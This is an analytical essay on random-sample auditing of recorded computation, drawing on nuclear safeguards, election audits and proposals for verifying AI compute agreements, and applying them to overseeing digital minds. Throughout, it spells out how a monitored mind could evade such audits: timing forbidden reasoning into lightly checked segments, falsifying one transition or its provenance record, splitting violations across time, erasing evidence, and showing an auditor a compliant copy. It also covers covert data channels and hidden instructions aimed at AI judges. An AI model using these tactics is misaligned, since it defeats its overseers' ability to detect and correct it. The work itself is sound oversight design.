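The main objection to value weights is that the mind can often choose when to break the rule. Suppose the rule forbids planning a break-in to a hospital's computers, and such a plan is worth 1,000 to the mind. The mind can wait and work out the plan in a segment the overseer valued at 1. The overseer checks that segment one time in 10,001, so the mind gains about 999 on average, almost the plan's full value. If the mind can have the forbidden thought in any segment, the overseer has to treat every segment as worth 1,000, which again requires the 7,850 checks.

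Weights therefore help only where the value of a violation is tied to something the mind can't move, such as an external output or access to equipment. For example, the overseer might run the gateway for all the mind's messages, open it for only 100 seconds a day and log a hash of everything sent. The mind then can't send messages outside those 100 seconds. Similarly, a mind that can operate laboratory equipment only during a booked hour can't misuse it at any other time.

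Even with a fixed output, the mind may be able to hide a violation by falsifying an earlier part of the record. This wouldn't work if the rule forbade any message containing a password from a fixed list, because the proof for the second in which the mind sends a message can compare that message with the list.

But if the rule forbids messages based on patients' files, the proof has to rely on the mind's own record of where its information came from. The mind could falsify that record earlier with one false transition in a lightly checked segment, and the later segment that sends the message would still pass its check. Extra checks on outputs are therefore reliable only for rules that a proof can test using the output and data that the mind can't change.

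### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's sampling plans for nuclear inspections start from the smallest diversion that matters, called a *significant quantity*. This is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during processing. The IAEA currently sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

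Inspectors divide the material into groups of similar items. For each group, they work out the minimum number of items that a country would have to falsify to divert one significant quantity:

D = significant quantity / average amount per item, rounded up

The sample-size formula described earlier then gives the number of items to check, with D as the number of bad items.

The next table applies this method to a hypothetical store holding 400 kilograms of plutonium in identical cans. The inspectors want a 90% chance of selecting at least one falsified can.

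| Plutonium per can | Cans in the store | Cans that must be falsified (D) | Cans to check | Share of cans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 50 | 1 | 45 | 90% |
| 2 kg | 200 | 4 | 88 | 44% |
| 0.1 kg | 4,000 | 80 | 114 | 2.9% |

The total amount of plutonium is the same in each row. A country that wants 8 kilograms has to falsify 80 of the smallest cans, but only one of the largest. Inspectors can plan for 80 bad cans because a country can't make a bomb from one can that holds 100 grams. This minimum comes from physics, so the country can't reduce it by cheating more cleverly. With 8-kilogram cans, inspectors have to check almost everything, as an overseer does when looking for a single bad second.

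The IAEA often uses lower targets than 90%. Its three common targets are 20%, 50% and 90%, which would mean checking 11, 32 or 88 of the store's 200 cans. The agency expects the risk of detection to deter countries but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable." An inspection game, by contrast, requires the inspector to put numbers on both the gain and the penalty.

Instead of emptying four cans, a country might take 40 grams from each of the 200, leaving every can only 2% short. The IAEA therefore divides the sample among measurement methods, some that detect nearly empty cans and others that detect smaller shortfalls.

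The IAEA also looks for *protracted diversion*, in which a country removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. Similarly, if an overseer applies a minimum to each day separately, the mind it oversees can stay just below that minimum every day.

### Election audits

In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the results from the voting machines, and continue until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the procedure for counties whose machines can export a record of how they read each ballot:

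1. At least 32 days before the election, the Secretary of State publishes the risk limits, which can't exceed 5% for statewide contests and 10% for countywide ones.
2. By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, each county uploads a list of where it has stored its ballots, the machines' reading of each one, and a hash of both files.
3. On the thirteenth day, people at a public meeting roll a ten-sided die to produce a random number of at least 20 digits, called the *seed*.
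4. A public algorithm uses the seed to select the ballots to check.
5. A board with members from different parties retrieves those ballots and records the votes by hand, and the state compares them with the machines' readings.
6. If the evidence doesn't meet the risk limit, the state draws more ballots. The audit ends when the limit is met or when officials have counted every ballot by hand.

As in a sealed audit, Colorado's counties must finalize their records before anyone knows which ballots the state will check. The state still uses this procedure. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice for the audit announced in the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025).

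The sample size depends on the margin of victory. Colorado's rule adopts formulas from *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012). The *diluted margin*, m, is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast. For a 10% risk limit, the audit can stop after 4.8/m ballots if it has found no errors.

In one of their examples, the winner gets 4,000 of 10,000 ballots and the runner-up gets 3,500, so the margin m is 5% of all ballots and the audit needs a sample of 96. This sample size depends on the smallest error that could change the winner. Each vote for the runner-up that a machine misreads as a vote for the winner increases the lead by two, so a false lead of 500 requires at least 250 misread ballots, or 2.5% of the total. A random sample of 96 has a 0.975⁹⁶, or about 9%, chance of missing all of them, which is just inside the risk limit.

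A 5% margin needs 96 ballots in a small town or a large state, while a 0.2% margin needs 2,400.

An audit can base its sample size on the reported margin, even though that margin is part of the result being tested. A cheat who reports a wider margin to reduce the sample has to falsify more ballots. If the true loser appears to win by 10% instead of 5%, the machines must have misread at least 500 of the 10,000 ballots. The audit then needs only 48 ballots, and a sample of that size would miss the fraud about 9% of the time.

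When the sample contains an error, Lindeman and Stark increase the sample rather than automatically fail the audit, because machines sometimes misread faint marks. In the 5% example, each error that wrongly added one vote to the winner's lead requires 28 more ballots, and each that added two requires 140. An overseer can't be as tolerant of a false transition, because a correctly run program never produces one.

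Auditors used the same method for two city contests in Merced, California, in 2011. The mayoral contest had a diluted margin of 2.7%, so they needed to check at least 178 of the 7,120 ballots. They posted the computer's reading of each ballot online before the draw, then checked 198 ballots to allow for a few errors and found none. A fixed 1% sample would have been only 71 ballots, with about a 62% chance of finding an error if the reported winner had lost.

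All this depends on the paper ballots being genuine. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit "might be mere theater" without good evidence that nobody has added, altered or lost ballots.

### Giving violations a minimum size

The IAEA knows the smallest diversion that matters before its inspectors arrive, and election officials calculate the smallest harmful error from the reported result. Both can use small samples when a harmful violation has to affect many items. An overseer can sometimes set up a mind's computation so that a harmful violation would likewise have to affect many segments.

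Suppose the rule forbids copying a confidential archive, and the smallest theft that would do real harm is 6 gigabytes. If the overseer's gateway limits the mind to 10 megabytes per second, the theft takes at least 600 seconds. A simple random sample of 429 of the day's 86,400 one-second segments would catch it 95% of the time, provided that the proof for each segment can detect forbidden data in that segment's output. If the gateway's log shows that the mind sent data during only 3,000 seconds of the day, the overseer can sample only those seconds and needs just 14 checks for the same chance of catching the theft.

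The limit has to apply to everything the mind sends over the period that matters, or the mind could spread the theft over several days. The limit also wouldn't help with a rule that the mind can break in a single short message, such as one containing a password.

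## How would inspectors use spot checks on large AI computing sites?

Governments may agree to limit AI, for example by banning training runs above a certain size or letting companies run only approved models. To enforce such rules, inspectors would need to know what thousands of specialised chips had computed. The chips' owners would want to keep their models, training data and customers' messages secret, especially if the inspectors worked for a rival state. Several researchers have proposed systems, all still at the design stage, in which owners would commit to a record of their computing and let inspectors check random samples of it.

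### Inspecting a sample of the chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of chips. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, and each chip holds part of the model's weights. Built-in software would interrupt each chip at random moments, copy the weights to the owner's storage, and save a hash of the copy where the owner can't alter it. The timing would be random because an owner who could predict it could swap in innocuous weights just before each copy.

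Inspectors examine the selected chips on site or at a neutral location. They check each serial number to make sure the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip, look for signs of tampering, and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner must supply a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights. The two sides then check the transcript to find out whether the training broke a rule, using a method meant to keep its contents confidential. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

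The number of chips to inspect depends on how many a forbidden run would need. If the run lasts as long as the inspection period, the formula is:

chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−fT)))

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of all chips that the run needs, f is the average number of copies each chip saves per day, and T is the length of the period in days.

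Suppose the world has ten million chips, each capable of 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and someone secretly trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. The run needs about 1,300 chips, or one in 7,800. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 5% of those 1,300 will have saved none. To have a 90% chance of finding a chip that has saved a copy, inspectors must examine about 19,000 chips a month. Shavit estimates that this comes to about 232,000 chips a year, which would take 232 inspectors each checking 1,000 chips a year. By comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

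Larger training runs are much easier to catch because they need a larger share of the chips. For an owner with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, Shavit estimates that it would take 24,300 inspections a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3's, 771 for one about 30 times larger, and 60 for one about 400 times larger. As with nuclear material, inspectors can check a small sample because a violation has a minimum size.

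These estimates apply only to runs that reach twice the legal limit, since weights copied before a run crosses the limit don't prove a violation. The scheme also can't detect someone who adapts an existing model on a few chips. It needs security features that many chips already in use lack. Some chips would have to be exempt because they run work, such as climate models, that the software can't easily distinguish from AI training.

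### A record can be reproducible and still false

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. The three technical ones are security features in chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. For the technical methods, the paper proposes *partial re-execution*, in which inspectors rerun random parts of the work a developer has declared.

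A declaration needs two properties, and rerunning a sample of the computation tests only the first. The declaration must be *faithful*, meaning that running the declared program produces the declared results. It must also be *unique*, meaning that nobody could feasibly produce a faithful declaration without having run that program.

For example, a developer that trained a model on forbidden data could submit "training" code that copies ready-made weights out of a data file at each step. Inspectors could rerun every step and get exactly the declared weights without learning how the developer made them.

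Inspectors therefore need extra constraints that make such a declaration hard to construct. Baker and colleagues suggest adding Choi and colleagues' checks on starting weights, data order and memorisation. They also suggest comparing the declaration with values that chips or network taps recorded during training. Power measurements could also show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing at the site. A cheat would then have little spare computing for inventing a training history, though they might free some by claiming to have run the same job twice.

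It is unclear which constraints would be enough to rule out false declarations, and researchers have tested only a few, in limited experiments. Random reruns rarely expose records pieced together from different training runs, so Baker and colleagues recommend checking every segment with tests that take little compute.

### Committing to all traffic

A 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a fuller system for rival states that don't trust each other's chips. Its author, Naci Cankaya, also did the work on bit-exact inference. The system separates recording from checking so that the recording devices can be very simple.

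Network taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of servers, without interpreting it. Each hash travels along an optical fibre that splits in two, so the operator and the inspectors receive it at almost the same time. The splitter is just fused glass, which both sides can examine under a microscope. The operator stores the traffic and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the taps send nothing else. Inspectors can challenge any part of the record for as long as the operator keeps the data. They can also recheck old records with newer software, so a cheat has to evade detection methods developed later as well as current ones.

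Even if the traffic is hashed, an operator could secretly send results out through tiny delays between packets, or through numbers in the packet headers that are normally arbitrary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway designed to remove these hidden channels. The gateway evens out the timing and replaces the arbitrary numbers before it hashes the contents. Some of these numbers must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections, so the two sides generate them with a joint coin-flip protocol.

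The gateway makes it hard to get the results of secret computing out of the site, but doesn't prevent the computing itself. It works only if guards ensure that no other cable or radio link exists. It also can't remove messages hidden in customers' prompts, because prompts can contain any text. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

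Data can leak without passing through the cables, for example through radio signals or changes in power use. MIRI considers it more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. One kilobit per second is about 11 megabytes a day. At that rate, smuggling out a model with 13 billion weights at two bytes each would take more than six years, but sending a short message would take only moments.

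### Rerunning samples in isolation

The inspectors choose hashes at random and send them through a one-way link to an isolated set of computers inside the operator's site. The operator supplies the data from which those hashes were computed. At least three groups of computers then examine the data, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, all built from separately sourced parts. Each group checks that the data matches the hashes, reruns the computation, and screens it for rule violations. A verdict leaves the isolated computers only if the groups agree, and it normally contains only the hashes and the fact that they passed.

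Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips that are too complex for anyone to fully trust. MIRI therefore proposes that a small, simple computer give these chips the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, so that a compromised chip can't simply copy that result to pass the check.

Once inspectors have reproduced a computation, they can easily check whether the model is on an approved list, but deciding whether someone used it for fraud takes judgement. MIRI suggests that AI systems could read the records and decide, but an operator could try to mislead them with instructions hidden in the text.

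If zero-knowledge proofs become practical, they could replace the isolated computers. MIRI's estimate uses zkLLM, an existing proof system that takes about 803 seconds on one graphics processor to prove one request to a 13-billion-weight model. At a site with 200,000 processors that answers 17 billion requests a day, 100 processors could prove about 11,000 of those requests. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

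That is a good result for so little computing, but 0.028% of 17 billion requests is nearly five million. If an operator needed only 1,000 forbidden requests a day, the inspectors would have about a 0.06% chance of catching the operator on any given day and about a 21% chance over a year. The existing proofs also cover a whole-number version of the model, which doesn't exactly match what the chips compute.

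### Cheats who can't risk exposure

MIRI claims that inspectors can guard far more easily against a state that must hide its cheating than against one that attacks openly. A state cheating in secret fails the first time inspectors notice, whereas an open attacker can keep trying until something works. Inspectors can therefore combine several imperfect checks, since the state has to get past all of them every time. The argument builds on Aumann and Lindell's work on covert security.

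The claim is convincing for violations that take a lot of computing, such as training a large model in secret, but much weaker for those that take only a few requests. MIRI also acknowledges that a state could practise its attack on a private copy of the system and wait to use the attack until it worked reliably.

### Fault or violation?

When a check fails, inspectors may not know why. The operator may have lied about the computation, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. MIRI calls this the *attribution problem*. States have less reason to fear detection if they can dismiss every failed check as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating.

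Suppose inspectors check 10,000 records a day and technical faults spoil one record in 100,000. An honest operator fails a check about every ten days. An operator with the same fault rate that also falsifies one record in 100,000 fails about every five days. Over a year, inspectors who know the normal fault rate would probably notice the difference, but they couldn't tell whether a fault or a violation caused any particular failure.

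MIRI proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common. An operator planning to cheat would have reason to make its equipment seem unreliable during these tests. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end with a finding of either a fault or deliberate cheating.

Some failures need less interpretation. An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails outright. If the rerun gives a different result, or the groups of computers disagree, the inspectors investigate. MIRI leaves open what such an investigation would involve, partly because that is a political question. This matters because the strength of the threat of exposure depends on how well inspectors can establish that someone cheated.

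### Zero-knowledge checks on training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to check the training of the largest models without showing inspectors the data, the weights or the model's design. The developer commits to all three before training starts. During training, the chips hash intermediate results from every layer at every step. Taps hash the messages between machines, which provides independent evidence that the training took place.

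The auditor signs the record to fix its contents, and only then reveals the random seed that selects what to check. The developer reruns the selected step and proves that the sampled values match the commitments and follow from the committed inputs. The developer can also commit in advance to a limit on total computing, and the proofs then include a running total that must stay below that limit.

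Each check also samples values within the step. If at least 1% of the values in a table of results are wrong, 4,605 random samples will miss them all in fewer than one in 10²⁰ checks. But if only one value in ten million is wrong, a sample of that size will find it about 0.05% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their approach to the PCP theorem, but their design samples the values directly, without the encoding that makes a single error detectable in a full proof.

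The system would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of this comes from making the chips give exactly the same results every time, which added 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on a model with 7 billion weights. The estimated cost of checking is a fraction of a percent of the training budget.

Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The new estimate is lower mainly because the proofs cover only a sample of the results. By Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' formula, the rest of the saving comes from specialised circuits, which reduce the work of proving each multiplication by a factor of about 11.

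They think a working proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, but they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving *backpropagation*, the step in training that works out how to change the weights. They say nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with a million or more weights, and that they might have to redesign the protocol if this turns out to be impossible. They presumably mean a proof in the arithmetic that chips normally use, since earlier systems have proved training steps in whole-number arithmetic. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several sites, or models that use only some of their weights for each token.

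The table compares the five designs.

| Design | What goes on record | Who draws the sample | Where the check takes place | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Hashes of weights on each chip, and of training transcripts | Inspectors choose chips | At the site or a neutral location, with a joint check of transcripts | Weights, data and settings |
| Partial re-execution, as in Baker and colleagues | Declared code, data and intermediate results | Inspectors choose parts to rerun | On chips that both sides guard, or that protect data from their users | Models, data and code |
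| Gateway by Cankaya and colleagues | Hashes of all traffic in and out | Inspectors choose hashes | In a separate facility that the design doesn't specify | The traffic itself |
| MIRI | Hashes of all traffic in and out | Inspectors choose hashes | On isolated computers inside the site | Everything except the agreed verdict |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Hashes of the initial setup, intermediate results and messages between machines | The auditor, after fixing the record | On the developer's machines, which produce a proof | Weights, data and model design |

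### Obstacles to use

Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from the traffic between chips that a site ran only the program it declared. Recording all this traffic is also difficult, because a connection that carries 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Taps between servers may therefore have to record random samples. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, although loyal employees might keep quiet.

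MIRI wants a system that states can install within weeks or months and that adds less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the monitored hardware. This would require mass-produced enclosures and power-line filters. Existing products aim to stop almost all leaks, and technicians assemble and test many of the filters by hand.

A reader of the draft raised the more basic objection that a government and its companies could build a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Even if the system works well at known sites, states would still need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed, but left the problem outside the design because he thinks its solutions are more political than technical. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards, which he considers feasible because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. But hundreds of thousands of these chips had already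 been sold by 2023, and governments may be unable to locate many of them.

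## What changes when the audited computation is a mind?

A brief search found no paper on spot-checking the committed trace of a mind. The closest work is *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), which argues that regulators may need to monitor harms that happen entirely inside an AI's private thoughts, for example if it creates other conscious beings within its mind and abuses them. The paper suggests an inspector for this rather than a cryptographic audit. Most claims about auditing a mind, including the calculations below, are therefore inferences from how the protocol works.

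### Rules that only a pattern breaks

A mind can break some rules without doing anything forbidden in any single second. It might leak a password one letter at a time, or piece together a patient's address by learning the street in the morning and the house number in the afternoon. An overseer that checks each second separately would miss these violations even if it checked every second of the day.

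Comparing the sampled seconds with one another helps very little. If a violation has two parts at different times, a 1% sample contains both about once in 10,000 audits. With three parts, the chance is one in a million.

The overseer could instead prove one continuous stretch of the day, which works if that stretch contains the whole pattern. But if the overseer uses its 864 proofs on one random stretch of 14.4 minutes, that stretch will contain all of a ten-minute pattern only 0.3% of the time, and it can never contain all of an hour-long pattern.

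A summary kept in the state, like the running count of messages in the first section, works better if a small amount of data captures everything about the past that the rule depends on.

| Rule | What the summary has to contain |
|---|---|
| No more than 100 messages in any 24 hours | The times of the last 100 messages |
| No messages after reading a patient's file | Whether the mind has read one |
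| No more than one megabyte copied from the archive | The number of bytes copied so far |
| Never work out where a patient lives | No short summary is known |

Under the first rule, for example, the mind may send a message only if its hundredth most recent message is more than 24 hours old. The last rule is much harder because the mind could combine almost any clues, so the summary might have to cover everything the mind has learned.

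The overseer also has to choose the summary before the run. If it later thinks of a new pattern to look for, it has to examine long stretches of the old record.

A summary makes a rule checkable, but a mind can still break the rule by falsifying a single transition. For example, a mind limited to 100 messages can reset its list of sent messages and send another. If the overseer's gateway keeps its own count, comparing that count with the list exposes this every time. A limit on thoughts can't be checked this way because there is no outside record of them.

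### What a violation leaves behind

A mind that reads a forbidden file at 9 a.m. may still remember it at noon. If it does, and the rule forbids having the file's contents in memory, all 10,800 one-second segments in between break the rule, and a random 1% sample is almost certain to include one. If the mind forgets the file after ten seconds, the chance of sampling a segment that breaks the rule falls to 9.6%.

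Auditing Tuesday's record normally can't reveal a violation from Monday, but it can if the mind still remembers the file. For this to work, the overseer has to check that Tuesday's first state is the same as Monday's last. Song similarly links the turns of a conversation with a language model by committing to the state before and after each turn.

Persistence doesn't help if the rule forbids only reading the file, because everything the mind does after 9 a.m. is allowed. Persistence also doesn't help expose a false transition, because the segments after it are correct given their starting states, as Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledged.

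*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes an audit of outsourced AI training that can detect more false steps because it replays longer stretches. The trainer saves its complete state at intervals, and the auditor reruns the training from the last saved state up to each sampled step. If a mind saved its state once a minute, a sample anywhere in a minute would expose a false transition in that minute's first second. With a 1% sample, the chance of this is 45%. For a false transition in the last second, the chance would be only 1%, and a mind that knew the schedule would choose that second. The average chance over all positions is 25%, but the auditor has to rerun 25% of the day.

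The mind may also be able to remove the evidence, either by erasing a memory with one false transition or by forgetting the file if the program allows deliberate forgetting. The overseer could require a log of everything the mind deletes, but the mind could falsify the log too. A memory can also be misleading evidence, since a mind may know a password only because a colleague told it.

An overseer might look for signs of a violation and check those moments more often. Xia and colleagues tested this by sampling more heavily from training steps with unusual reported values. In three training runs, the unusual group included nine of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only one of 15 skipped updates. With sample sizes chosen for a 90% chance of hitting a bad step, this method took 49% and 67% less audit time than uniform sampling in two tests with altered learning rates, but 38% more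 when the skipped updates didn't look unusual. Xia and colleagues chose these sample sizes knowing where the bad steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A mind could also make its violations look ordinary.

### Past states are copies of the mind

Each state that the mind saves for the audit is a complete copy of the mind that someone could run. Dividing a day of computation into one-second segments produces 86,401 of these copies.

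The size of each copy depends on how the mind works. It might be a *brain emulation*, a program that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to behave like it. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail is necessary.

A 2008 roadmap for brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gives storage estimates for a human brain ranging from 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits. The upper figure appears to be an arithmetic error, because the roadmap's assumptions of 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment give 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits. The corrected range is about 0.6 to 14 petabytes, where a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes. A model that tracked individual molecules would need far more storage.

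*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a figure of one petabyte for the human cortex. At that size, storing a mind's state every second would take about 86,000 petabytes a day. Just over 2,000 such minds would produce as much data every day as the paper estimates existed in the whole world in 2024. A processor that hashes a gigabyte per second would need a million seconds to hash each state, so keeping up with one mind would take a million processors.

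The mind can save and hash only the parts of its state that have changed, which reduces the storage and processors it needs. If 1% changed each second, it would need about 865 petabytes of storage a day and 10,000 processors. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that standard brain simulations update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second. In one of the roadmap's models, half of the data describes which neurons are connected, and this changes slowly. Saving only the changes might therefore cut the total by no more than about half. The reduction could be larger for simulations that update a synapse only when a signal arrives, or for a mind built like today's language models, whose weights stay fixed while they run.

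The mind could also save complete states less often and rerun the program to recover the seconds in between. The figures in the table are for a one-petabyte state and an audit of a random 1% of seconds.

| Complete state saved | Storage per day | Computation rerun for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Every second | 86,000 petabytes | 14 minutes |
| Every minute | 1,440 petabytes | 6 hours |
| Every hour | 24 petabytes | 23 hours |

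Rerunning an ordinary program only uses computing time, but rerunning a mind may also repeat its experiences. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If they are right, a mind that saved its state once an hour would relive almost its whole day, including anything painful, to verify 14 minutes of it.

### Theft and deletion

A thief who stole the archive could run the mind without its consent. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating such software can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They also warn that attackers could experiment on exact copies to find psychological weaknesses, then use what they learned against every other copy. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can control who uses their computers, and more likely to destabilise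 world politics if computing time is easy to steal.

Encrypting the archive only partly protects the mind, because it still has to decrypt some states to prove the sampled segments. Keeping fewer states would protect it better. If the mind sealed its record every minute and the overseer immediately chose which segments to audit, the mind could delete most of those states within minutes. At one petabyte per state, it would hold roughly 60 petabytes at a time instead of 86,000, plus the states it still needed for proofs. The chance of catching a violation would stay the same if each second still had a 1% chance of selection. But the overseer could no longer go back and check more of the day, so keeping the mind safe conflicts with the long retention period the overseer wants.

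Even if every saved state is a copy of a person, deleting one while the mind continues seems very different from killing the mind, because on Bostrom and Shulman's view of repeated runs, a state that nobody runs adds no experience. They also give reasons to keep some past states. An earlier version of a mind could approve or veto later changes to its personality, and society could compensate early AIs by reviving them. The mind may therefore want to keep a few backups for itself. It also can't be sure that others have deleted their copies, because nobody can prove that no copy remains.

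### What an open check reveals

The overseer could inspect the sampled segments openly instead of asking for zero-knowledge proofs. In the running example, this exposes 14.4 minutes of the mind's thinking each day, or about 88 hours a year, at moments the mind can't foresee.

Because the audited seconds are scattered, a 1% sample includes at least one second from 45% of the mind's one-minute private conversations and 99.8% of its ten-minute ones. Sampling therefore exposes part of almost every long private episode, as reliably as it catches violations of the same length.

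The overseer may also see far more than the sampled seconds. To rerun one second, it needs the mind's state at the start, which contains all its memories. A hash tree over the memory lets the mind reveal only the parts that the program uses in that second, but this doesn't help a brain emulation that updates every neuron.

A zero-knowledge proof hides all of this, apart from what a failed proof might reveal. But generating the proofs takes about 19 hours of machine time a day in the running example, compared with 14 minutes for rerunning the same seconds.

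Private proofs also help the overseer. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* argues that refusing a check that demonstrably protects one's secrets reveals as much as the audit would have. This argument is only partly convincing for a mind, which might also refuse because the check would take 19 hours of machine time or could lead to a false accusation.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a compromise in which a digital inspector sees everything, reports whether it found criminal activity and then discards its memories of the inspection. All parties could examine the inspector's source code in advance. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a similar system in which a present-day language model reads the private data inside secure hardware and gives the outside party only true-or-false answers. In tests, the system distinguished computer code that met the requirements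 from code that didn't.

An inspector like this could judge compliance with rules such as "be kind" that are too vague for a proof. But it can make mistakes, and both sides have to trust the hardware. The most private version of Agentic Witnessing runs only small models, which may miss subtle violations.

### False alarms across a population

Suppose a check on a good segment fails one time in a million. A mind that faces 864 checks a day would then get a false alarm about once every three years. A million such minds would face about 864 false accusations a day in total. This error rate isn't especially pessimistic, since Song's target for honest failures is about one in a million per response.

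Most failed audits could involve innocent minds. If 1,000 out of a million minds each broke the rule for one second a day, a 1% sample would catch about ten of them and raise 864 false alarms, so nearly 99% of the accusations would be false. A larger sample wouldn't improve this proportion, because it would increase correct and false accusations by the same factor.

False alarms are especially harmful when penalties are large enough to make up for a low chance of detection. If a violation is worth one day of running time and the penalty is 100 days, an honest mind loses an average of about 32 days a year to false alarms.

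The overseer can avoid most of these penalties by letting the mind prove the same segment again on different hardware. If the errors are independent, both attempts fail only once in a trillion checks, or about once every three years across the whole population. Repeating the proof doesn't help a cheat, because the segment stays the same and a false transition fails every time.

A second attempt also can't fix an error from the original run. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the mind's memory, the sealed record contains a false transition. The mind could run every segment on two machines and compare the results before sealing, which would take one extra run. The overseer still can't simply excuse isolated failures, but opening the segment to investigate each one would expose the private thoughts of many innocent minds.

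### Punishing a mind that can copy itself

The threat of being shut down is weaker for a mind that can copy itself. Suppose a group of 1,000 copies shares one goal, and each copy breaks the rule for one second. The overseer catches about ten and shuts them down. The other 990 or so succeed, and the group can make new copies to replace the ones it lost.

Bostrom and Shulman expect that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group will undermine laws that rely on personal punishment. They suggest that penalties may have to target the group's goals or the minds' creators. They also suggest that closely related copies may share responsibility, just as a person remains responsible for what they did years ago.

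Punishing the whole group for one copy's failed check makes false alarms much worse. With 1,000 copies, 864 checks per copy per day and an error rate of one in a million per check, an honest group has a 58% chance of at least one false alarm each day. The overseer would have to eliminate nearly all false alarms before collective penalties could be fair. Limits on behavior also have to apply to the group as a whole, because 1,000 copies that may each send 100 messages can send 100,000 in total.

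Copying also makes the audit easier to evade, because a mind could present one well-behaved copy for auditing while another broke the rule elsewhere. Even a full proof wouldn't reveal this. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a zero-knowledge proof has no link to a live running program. The overseer therefore also has to control the hardware on which copies can run.

### The case for each method

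A mind with a fixed amount of computing power has a strong reason to prefer sampling. If a full proof takes as much work as running the computation 80 times, a mind with one machine could think for only about 18 minutes a day and would spend the rest of the day on the proof. If it proved only a 1% sample, it could think for more than 13 hours a day, not counting the work of committing to the computation.

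A random audit does little to show that an honest mind followed the rules. If an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the mind broke a rule for one second, that chance is still 9.9% after the mind passes an audit of 1% of its computation. A full proof would almost eliminate the suspicion and remove the need for extreme penalties. If the mind proved each segment soon after running it, it could also delete its past states without waiting for the auditor to choose which segments to check.

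An overseer of a million minds would need 80 million machines working continuously for full proofs, or 800,000 for a 1% sample. The overseer has more reason to demand full proofs when punishing one copy wouldn't deter the others. Full proofs would require an even lower error rate, because checking every segment produces 100 times as many false alarms as checking 1%.
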